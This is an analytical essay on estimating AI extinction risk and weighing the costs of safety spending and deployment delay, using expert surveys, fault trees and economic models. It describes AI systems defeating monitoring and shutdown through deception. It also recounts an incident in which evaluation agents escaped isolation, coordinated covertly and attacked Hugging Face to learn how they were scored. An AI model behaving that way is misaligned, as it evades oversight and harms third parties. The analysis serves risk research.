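Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Rounding explains part of the gap, since people tend to answer 5% or 10%, and the means are closer. But respondents were assigned their question at random, so the wording probably had some effect too. Wording can affect the general public's answers enormously. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, with much lower estimates when the question included example odds of other rare events.

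The choice between the median and the mean also matters. For the broadest question, the mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The mean gives every answer equal weight, so it is the right estimate for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, but someone who regards the highest answers as mistakes has a reason to stay nearer the median.

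Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond to the survey. Katja Grace, who led it, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. The median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists did not produce the headline figure. It may still be inaccurate, because people who have barely considered a question are a weak source on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts are the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject raises concern, or because concerned people are more likely to learn about it.

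Samples chosen in other ways give very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40% to 60% range to a similar question at a Harvard event, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the topic. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. That agreement should carry little weight, since the models learned from overlapping text.

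People with good forecasting records also disagree. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, but its 11 members' estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Five of them had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before joining the group, and their combined estimate was 14%.

The group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives small probabilities more influence than a simple average does. In a later set of forecasts, Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster described wavering between 0.2% and 20% and considered taking the geometric average, 2%. If the forecaster finds both numbers equally believable, an expected-value model should use the ordinary average, 10%, which is five times as high.

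The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the newest expert forecasts, which date from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

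Another panel looks much more pessimistic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They gave a one-in-five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that an event kills just 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031. A dangerous capability can exist without killing anyone, which may account for some of the difference. An analyst who took the probability of "catastrophe" from one panel and used it in a model built on the other's definition would be wrong by a large factor.

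### Building a probability from its parts

Engineers often need the probability of a failure that has never happened. Paté-Cornell describes how they list the classes of scenarios that could lead to it, divide each into steps, and estimate the steps one at a time. The probability that two events both happen is

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A).

Even when there is no evidence about a whole sequence of events, there may be evidence about its individual steps. For example, the designers of the first nuclear power plants used data from US Navy submarine reactors. Tests, engineering models and expert opinion can fill the gaps. Paté-Cornell recommends consulting several experts, each on the parts they know from experience, and bringing them together to compare their information when they disagree.

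A fault tree is a diagram of this reasoning, with the failure at the top and its possible causes below. The causes are joined by "and" where several things must go wrong together and by "or" where one is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system can do serious harm only if automated monitoring, human review and the shutdown procedure all fail, and that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. But if the system is deceptive enough to defeat all three at once in 5% of cases, they fail together about fifty times as often, even if each safeguard's overall failure rate is still one in ten. Paté-Cornell warns about shared causes such as earthquakes and floods, and with AI the shared cause could be the system itself.

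*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out that older methods also miss feedback loops and diffuse influences, such as a poor safety culture or pressure to release products quickly, because they trace an accident back along a chain of events to one root cause. A tree that includes only technical failures may therefore give too low a probability.

Even a very simple breakdown makes a forecast easier to question. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance that AI causes a million deaths if superintelligence arrives, and a 20% chance if it does not. Together these imply

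0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%.

Twelve of the 40 percentage points come from worlds without superintelligence, where the forecaster was thinking of AI-powered war and misuse. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near can see from this split how much of the estimate would remain.

Uncertainty about the probability of each step can make the average risk much higher than the median. Suppose four steps must all happen, and each independently has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal odds. The average probability that all four happen is 6.25%, but the median is only 0.8%. About two-thirds of the average comes from the one case in 16 where all four steps are likely. An expected-value model should use 6.25%, but most of the risk lies in a few very dangerous worlds, so it would be valuable to know whether ours is one of them. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that the best early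 sign is whether aligning AI with human intentions turns out to be easy, and cautions that the essay's results depend on quite specific assumptions about how the steps fit together.

### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should not use such estimates. They start with how a forecaster could convince a skeptic. Car insurers can point to past accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI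 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

A good record on other questions does not show which forecaster is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, so a forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks by a factor of ten thousand without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They also consider it illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom based on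 estimates that nobody can justify to them.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still hold beliefs about the risk and express them in vaguer words, such as "negligible". Numbers let others see how those beliefs change with the evidence. Hickman imagines a skeptic who puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, which nobody could have detected if the skeptic had only called the risk "negligible". A 1% chance of raising the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's original estimate.

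Hickman also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. The example does not show that anyone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.1% risk, and decisions can depend on that difference. In the earlier example, no program could justify a six-month delay if the total risk was 0.1%.

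A stronger argument for rough estimates, from AI Impacts, is that every policy is a bet on the future. A government that leaves AI alone because the probabilities are unreliable is also acting on a view of the risk. Unreliable estimates are a good reason to test a decision over a wide range of values, and to prefer rules that don't require a single probability where such rules exist, but they are no reason to assume that the risk is zero.

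### Evidence from experiments and incidents

Laboratory evidence avoids some of these problems but does not give a probability. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They judged whether each study measured the right thing and covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They then rated the evidence for each property.

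- They rated six properties "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score a system) and goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that fits the training but is wrong elsewhere).
- They rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". The strongest study pointed against it.
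- They rated autonomous replication "speculative", because the two available studies disagreed.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to mean that some evidence supports the property but has serious limitations, mostly because the tests were artificial. The rating does not mean that the property is unlikely. It is compatible with a risk of 0.1% or 50%, so it cannot be used in an expected-value calculation. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

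An incident in July 2026 is directly relevant to its main reservation. OpenAI agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

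This break-in had a real victim, so the objection about artificial tests is now weaker for agency. The apparent motive resembles reward hacking. It also suggests some awareness of being in a test, which counts against the "weakly implausible" rating for at least these newer systems. But the agents were in an evaluation of their hacking skills, and the incident is not evidence that they wanted to survive, copy themselves or gain lasting power.

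To update the estimated probability of catastrophe after such an incident, an analyst has to judge how much more likely the incident would be in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If it would be three times as likely, and the earlier estimate was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, the new odds are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. An analyst who thinks the incident was equally likely in both worlds should not change the estimate.

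### The risk a measure removes

The cost of a safety measure should be compared with how much the measure reduces the risk, not with the total risk, even if the estimate of the total is perfect. Posner made the mistake of using the total risk for asteroids, and it is just as easy to make with AI.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of takeover risk with and without regulation. The example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If development proceeds at full speed, the probability of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. If regulators require companies to keep their assessed risk below a limit, it falls to about 40%. The AI Futures Project chose these figures "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about them. The benefit of the regulation is the difference,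 about 35 percentage points. Crediting the regulation with all 75 points would more than double its estimated benefit. An analyst who looked only at the remaining 40% risk might wrongly conclude that the regulation had failed.

The next table applies several estimates to the six-month testing program from the earlier example, which had to cut the risk of extinction by 0.27 points to break even. It treats each estimate as a risk of extinction, although some cover less severe outcomes.

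| Estimate | Total risk | Share of it the program must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 71% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | 2% | 14% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, median | 5% | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | 10% | 3% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | 1% |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | 0.4% |

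The right-hand column shows how the dispute over total risk affects this decision. Few people would expect six months of testing to remove 71% of the danger, while 1% seems modest. Between those extremes, the decision depends on an estimate of how effective the testing is, which none of the surveys provides. The gap between the slow and rapid forecasts does not provide it either, because it measures how much more danger experts expect in one world than in the other, and no particular policy is sure to move us between them.

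### Growth and health

The models in the previous section use growth rates of 10% a year (Jones) and 30% (Growiec and Prettner). Experts surveyed in June and July 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expect much slower growth. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast for advanced economies is 5% growth in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert sees a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Growth in emerging and developing economies, which was 4.4% in 2025, is forecast to reach only about 6%, partly because some respondents fear that AI and robots will take the manufacturing jobs that have helped poor countries become richer.

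An economy could have ordinary productivity growth for years and still reach 5% by 2050, so ordinary growth now is only weak evidence against a forecast for that year. The timing still affects the cost of delay, because gains that begin later are worth less today. The analyst therefore needs to estimate when the extra growth will start as well as how large it will be.

The same experts expect US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. They expect annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which were about 2.5 million in 2023, to fall to 1.65 million in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Many respondents doubted that new treatments would be the key factor in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep these death rates high.

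These gains are large but fall far short of the doubled lifespans that account for most of Jones's higher cutoffs. If AI immediately raises growth to 5% and lengthens lives by a factor of 95/85, Jones's second model gives the following results.

| Curvature (γ) | 5% growth only | 5% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 8.4% |

Jones's own figures for γ = 2 were 4.9% and 29%. Replacing his illustrative health benefit with an expert forecast removes most of the tolerance for risk. Even 8.4% is on the high side, because the experts do not expect the full gains for decades. Experts surveyed by the same institute put the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid. Extinction must be less likely than that, so adopting AI may still be worth the risk, but with γ = 2 the decision is no longer easy.

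GDP leaves out part of what users gain from AI. The experts predict that the average American chatbot user would need to be paid about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A relatively small number of heavy users pull this average up. The cost of delaying a new system should include only how much more people value it than the systems they already have, because they keep those systems during the delay.

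### What safety costs

Compliance spending on staff, auditors, tests and paperwork is the easiest part of the safety tax to record and often the smallest. The other parts are lost performance and delay.

One proposal from the AI Futures Project would impose all three costs. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Paying auditors to check this is a compliance cost. The opportunity cost of the 25% is what the company could have earned with that computing power. Because companies would still use most of their computing power for paying customers, their accounts might look healthy while the public waited longer for better systems. For the same reason, the direct cost in the six-month example was only about 1% of the total.

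Analysts can best measure lost performance by holding the quality of the work constant. If a safer system needs twice the computing power to do a task equally well, the extra computing is the cost of safety. The AI Futures Project considers a much larger loss, in which companies coordinate on safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. A company can make up for inefficient methods by buying more computers or by taking longer, so to avoid double counting, the model should include only the cost the company actually bears.

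Restricted access falls between lost performance and delay. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. For users with typical American preferences, the average loss was at most roughly $450 a month, because that is the figure for giving up AI altogether and other chatbots remained available.

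Some safety features cost little. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, software that flags unusual behavior, which can make a system safer while reducing the cost of inspection and maintenance. They add that cheaper safety features are more likely to reach future systems, so research that lowers their cost has a benefit beyond the money saved. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend 23 "low-regret" policies in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* The term usually means that a policy is worth having under many views of the risk. Such a policy may still cost money, and the analyst should record how much.

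### Whether regulation costs lives by lowering incomes

Opponents of regulation sometimes argue that it causes some deaths by making society poorer, because people with less money spend less on safe homes, healthy habits and medical care. *Important question*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favors limited regulation, applies this argument to AI. It estimates that every $75 million or so of lost income causes one death. A rule that costs more than this for each life it saves would cause more deaths than it prevents.

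The mechanism is plausible, but the threshold rarely changes a decision. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so a rule that costs $75 million per life saved fails an ordinary cost-benefit test by a wide margin. In the six-month example, the program's $7.6 trillion in lost income and direct cost would cause about 101,000 deaths, at one death per $75 million. Valuing each death at $10 million adds $1 trillion to the total and raises the break-even risk reduction from 0.27 to 0.30 points. Even this increase is probably too large, since people value income partly for the health and safety it buys, and the model already counts all of the lost income.

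The argument is stronger if the analyst counts only lives. The example already included 150,000 deaths from delayed medical progress, and adding 101,000 deaths raises the required cut in extinction risk from 0.044 to 0.074 percentage points.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute also argues that the death toll from compliance costs grows over time, because the money would otherwise have earned a return. In its example, a rule costs $1 billion and saves 50 lives after five years. Three-quarters of the money would have gone into investments that earn 7% a year, and the income loss that causes one death rises by 2% a year. It concludes that induced deaths offset the 50 saved lives after about ten years. But if the lost investment simply compounds, these inputs give 13 deaths at first, 19 after ten years, and 50 only after about 33 years.

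The compounding also leads to implausible conclusions. At the same rates, the loss from not investing $1,000 would outweigh 50 lives after about three centuries. The calculation compounds the money indefinitely but omits what the 50 survivors and their children would earn and invest. A fair comparison has to treat both sides the same way.

### Why benefits and risks have to vary together

The 2026 forecasts give some numerical support to Jones's point that AI's benefits and dangers rise together. In them, rapid progress brings faster growth and longer lives, but also five times the risk of catastrophe by 2100. An analyst who combines enthusiasts' growth rates with skeptics' risk estimates is therefore modeling a scenario that neither group expects.

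To see what can go wrong, suppose the six-month program removes a tenth of the risk, which is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Suppose also that the two cases are equally likely, and that AI adds three percentage points to growth in the rapid case and one in the slow case. The other inputs stay the same, and catastrophe again means extinction. All of these are round numbers for illustration.

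| | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the program | $24.1 trillion | $9.1 trillion |
| Cut in risk | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Value of the cut | $34.0 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
| Net value | +$9.9 trillion | −$2.3 trillion |
| Net value if the analyst assumes an average cut of 0.6 points in both worlds | −$3.7 trillion | +$11.3 trillion |

Ignoring the connection does no harm if the government has to decide before it knows which world it is in, because the average net value is $3.8 trillion in both of the last two rows and the program passes either way. But if the government can first see how fast AI is progressing, an analyst who ignores the connection will reject the program when progress is rapid, because delay is expensive then, even though that is when the program is most needed. The same analyst will adopt the program when progress is slow and it isn't worth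 the cost.

The connection also matters for whether to proceed with AI at all, even when the government decides only once, because people enjoy the benefits only if they survive. In both cases, modelers can account for the connection by estimating the risk, the benefits and the cost of safety separately for each of a few possible speeds of AI progress, then weighting the results by how likely each speed is.

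## Calculating how much to spend on safety

If developers will build more capable AI whatever the risk, society only has to choose how much to spend on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats this choice as a companion to Jones's earlier question of whether to adopt AI at all.

Jones starts by comparing AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their activity so much in response that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as high, which suggests giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

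The comparison shows that a rich country will give up a great deal to avoid deaths, but Jones acknowledges that it doesn't establish 4% as the right amount. In an earlier study of Covid-19, he and two colleagues assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic. Also, people in 2020 knew that staying at home lowered their chance of infection, whereas nobody knows nearly as much about what lowers the risk from AI.

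The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. But society should pay at most this much to remove the whole risk, and the spending may remove only part of it.

### The spending rule

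Let y be income, x safety spending and c = y − x what is left for consumption. The probability of extinction is δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth V, measured in utility and discounted to today. Society chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × V.

One more dollar for safety costs u′(c) in lost consumption and gains −δ′(x) × V in better chances of survival. At the best budget the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

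x/c = η × δ × v.

Here η is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v = V/(c × u′(c)), is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average US consumption, which was $56,000 per person in 2023.

For a low-end case, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

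0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

He concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. Because v is measured in years of consumption, this figure is a share of one year's consumption. If the spending has to be spread over ten years to achieve this reduction, it comes to 0.18% a year, or about $55 billion at today's US GDP.

The rule also holds only at the best budget, so it can't be applied by plugging in today's elasticity. When the budget is tiny, the elasticity is low even if every dollar is very effective, because 1% more spending is a tiny sum and hardly changes the risk. Finding the best budget requires an assumption about how risk falls over the whole range of possible spending.

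### Jones's estimates

Jones assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The rest remains however much society spends. The parameter α measures how quickly the removable part shrinks. To make α easier to judge, Jones sets it through another number, ξ, the share of the removable risk that society would eliminate by spending a full year's GDP.

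| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the catastrophe happens or doesn't (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

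The curvature of utility is 2, the discount rate is 1% a year, and future generations have zero weight. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. Readers who doubt this assumption can use a lower δ₀.

With the baseline inputs, Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best budget is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best budget falls to 5.9%.

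For some inputs, the best budget is zero because even the first dollar spent on safety brings less benefit than it costs. In the model, this happens if the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones draws the inputs at random 10 million times from the ranges in the table, with every value in a range equally likely. He then repeats the exercise with two changes, giving weight to a future population as large as today's and raising the top of the risk range from 2% to 10%.

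| Best spending, share of GDP per year | Only people alive today | Future people included | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Median | 6.4% | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| Simulations with zero spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Including future people roughly triples the value of survival and raises the baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5%, because each newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of an average adult.

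### A mismatch of units

These budgets are larger than their inputs justify. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Eliminating two-thirds of it is therefore worth about 40%, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to do so would cost 158%, about four times as much.

The error comes from measuring spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which makes the benefit look ten times too large relative to the cost. The error is easiest to see in slides from August 2025, where Jones describes the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person.

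When costs and benefits are in the same units, the first dollar of safety spending returns only about 40 cents, so the best baseline budget is zero. Jones's percentages are still useful because, with a ten-year horizon, each is correct for a risk ten times as large as the one Jones matched it to. The correct budget is 15.8% for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%.

The next table gives the corrected budgets as a share of GDP per year for ten years. The calculations use Jones's other baseline inputs, including the assumption that spending can remove at most half of the risk.

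| Risk with no spending | A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 6.9% |

As safety spending becomes more effective, the best budget first rises and then falls because society finishes the useful work sooner. Including future people also matters more than before, because it raises the corrected budget for a 1% risk from zero to 4.9%.

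After the correction, the best budget is zero in about 85% of the simulations, up from 33% with the same ranges of inputs. If the risk can be as high as 10%, that share falls to about half.

In the abstract of the published version, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered. On the corrected figures, a policymaker who otherwise accepts the baseline inputs would need to believe the risk is at least 2.6% to justify spending that much. That is below the 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, although their respondents were considering a much longer period than ten years. A budget of this size can therefore still be justified, but only by assuming a higher risk, more effective spending or some concern for future people.

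### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so Jones's range of 0% to 99% for ξ reflects ignorance. Treating every value in that range as equally likely is itself a strong assumption. It puts the average at about 50%, so in about half of the simulations, spending a year's GDP on safety would eliminate more than half of the removable risk. Choosing a different range would change the average budget even without new evidence about AI.

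The shape of the risk function matters as much as the range. A year of US GDP is about $31 trillion, and nobody has experience of spending on that scale. To apply the baseline assumption to a realistic budget, the analyst has to extrapolate downward by a factor of thousands. The first $1 billion would then cut the probability of extinction by about 1 in 9 million, which is less than the 1 in 3.4 million needed to break even in the earlier example, where extinction costs $3,400 trillion.

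The first billion could easily be far more effective than that. Researchers presumably start with the most promising projects, and some inexpensive tests or security measures might prevent a large share of the danger. Suppose the first $10 billion removes 2% of a 1% risk and further money achieves nothing. That reduction is worth $680 billion, so failing to spend the $10 billion would be a serious mistake. But the best budget is $10 billion, not 1% of GDP. Evidence that safety work deserves more money therefore doesn't show that it deserves hundreds of billions of dollars.

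Talent and ideas may limit how much can usefully be spent on safety. At $1 million a year for each researcher, including computing, 1% of US GDP would pay for about 310,000 people, 15 times the number of AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited to their survey. Hiring that quickly would mostly raise salaries or bring in people with little to contribute at first. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum post introducing a model of future donations, PierreChuzeville (2026) also asks how much new money the field could use well.

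A budget of several percent of GDP makes more sense if it includes lost output, as the Covid-19 figure does. Most of that 4% was activity that people gave up, and very little was research. The closest equivalent for AI is slower development. In the six-month example, delay cost about $49 billion a day, so 1% of GDP for ten years, or about $3 trillion, would cover roughly two months of delay. Whether that delay would remove more risk than $3 trillion of research again depends on how effective each is.

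Modelers can at least avoid reducing this uncertainty to a single number. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown from the start. A simpler approach is to report the break-even risk reduction for each proposed budget. Ten years of spending at 1% of GDP costs about $3.1 trillion, so to break even it has to cut the probability of extinction by 0.09 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,100. If the risk is 1%, the spending has to remove about an eleventh of it.

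### What society spends now

Published figures cover only part of current safety spending. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists the main philanthropic funders. Their grants add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives money to another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

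Government spending on safety is harder to isolate. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts total US federal spending on non-defense AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and safety can account for only part of that.

AI companies probably spend more on safety than philanthropists do, but they don't publish comparable totals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. If 5% of all US private investment in AI had gone to safety in 2025, that would have been about $14 billion, based on the $285.9 billion total in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This is only a guess at the scale, because that investment also funds many businesses that do no frontier research.

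The philanthropic money expected in 2026, all of the federal research money and the guess for company spending add up to about $19 billion. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, about 16 times as much. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." The comparison supports him only if large budgets remain effective. The $1.8 billion from philanthropists would break even if it reduced the risk by just 1 in 1.9 million.

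Donations to AI safety may grow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Safety would receive only a fraction of that, since the figure covers all causes. Relying on such donations also ties the safety budget to the market value of the companies that create the risk. Jones suggests another source of funding, a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI.

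### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley arrive at a large budget without modeling how risk responds to spending. They consider a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, where a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

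Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such an event. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and saves, on average, 181,500 of 330 million lives. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that value goes to Americans already alive.

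These are cautious choices. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points a better estimate. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The calculation also ignores lives saved abroad. A measure that is too expensive for the United States alone could be worthwhile if several countries shared the cost.

Shulman and Thornley justify safety spending with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. They prefer this to an argument based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If taken seriously, that argument would require present citizens to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk, and a democratic government that demanded such sacrifices would lose most of its support.

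The main objection is that the 0.1-point cut is a judgment unsupported by measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. The cut is about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk per decade that they derive from published estimates, and the package would still pass if the cut were only 0.062 points. But there are no data to refute a skeptic who thinks the measures would do a tenth as much as claimed.

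Combining the measures makes the problem worse for AI. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion of the total for AI safety and governance, while defenses against pandemics take about $300 billion. They can justify the pandemic measures separately, from the cost of Covid-19 and the historical frequency of pandemics, but there is no comparable record for AI. A package can pass a cost-benefit test even when some of its parts waste money, so the AI measures need their own test. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI would have to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to break even. The next $10 billion would have to achieve the same cut again.

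## Calculating how long to delay deployment

Delaying deployment is another way to lower the risk from AI, if researchers use the time well to make the system safer. But during the delay, people go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics continue. A timing model weighs these harms and dangers against the gain in safety to find the best launch date.

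Timing models distinguish state risk from step risk. State risk grows with the time spent at a capability level, so waiting longer increases it. Step risk comes from each advance, however fast it is made. The simplest models treat the launch of a very capable AI as a single dangerous step and the period before it as the risky state.

### The launch rule

Suppose that people die at a rate m while they wait, and that a successful launch would give everyone still alive a very long life. The launch has a probability P of killing everyone. Safety research lowers P at a proportional rate k, so after t years P = p₀e^(−kt), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. To keep the problem simple, give no value to the years people live before the launch. The best date is then the one that maximizes a person's chance of living to see a successful launch,

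e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

Waiting slightly longer lowers the risk by kP per unit of time. It also kills people at the rate m, which is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m(1 − P). The two are equal when

P = m/(m + k).

Society should launch when the risk falls to this level, or immediately if it is already lower. If people have 40 years left to live on average, m is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. With a starting risk of 50%, the rule gives the following results.

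| Fall in risk per year | Launch once risk is at or below | Best wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None | 50% |
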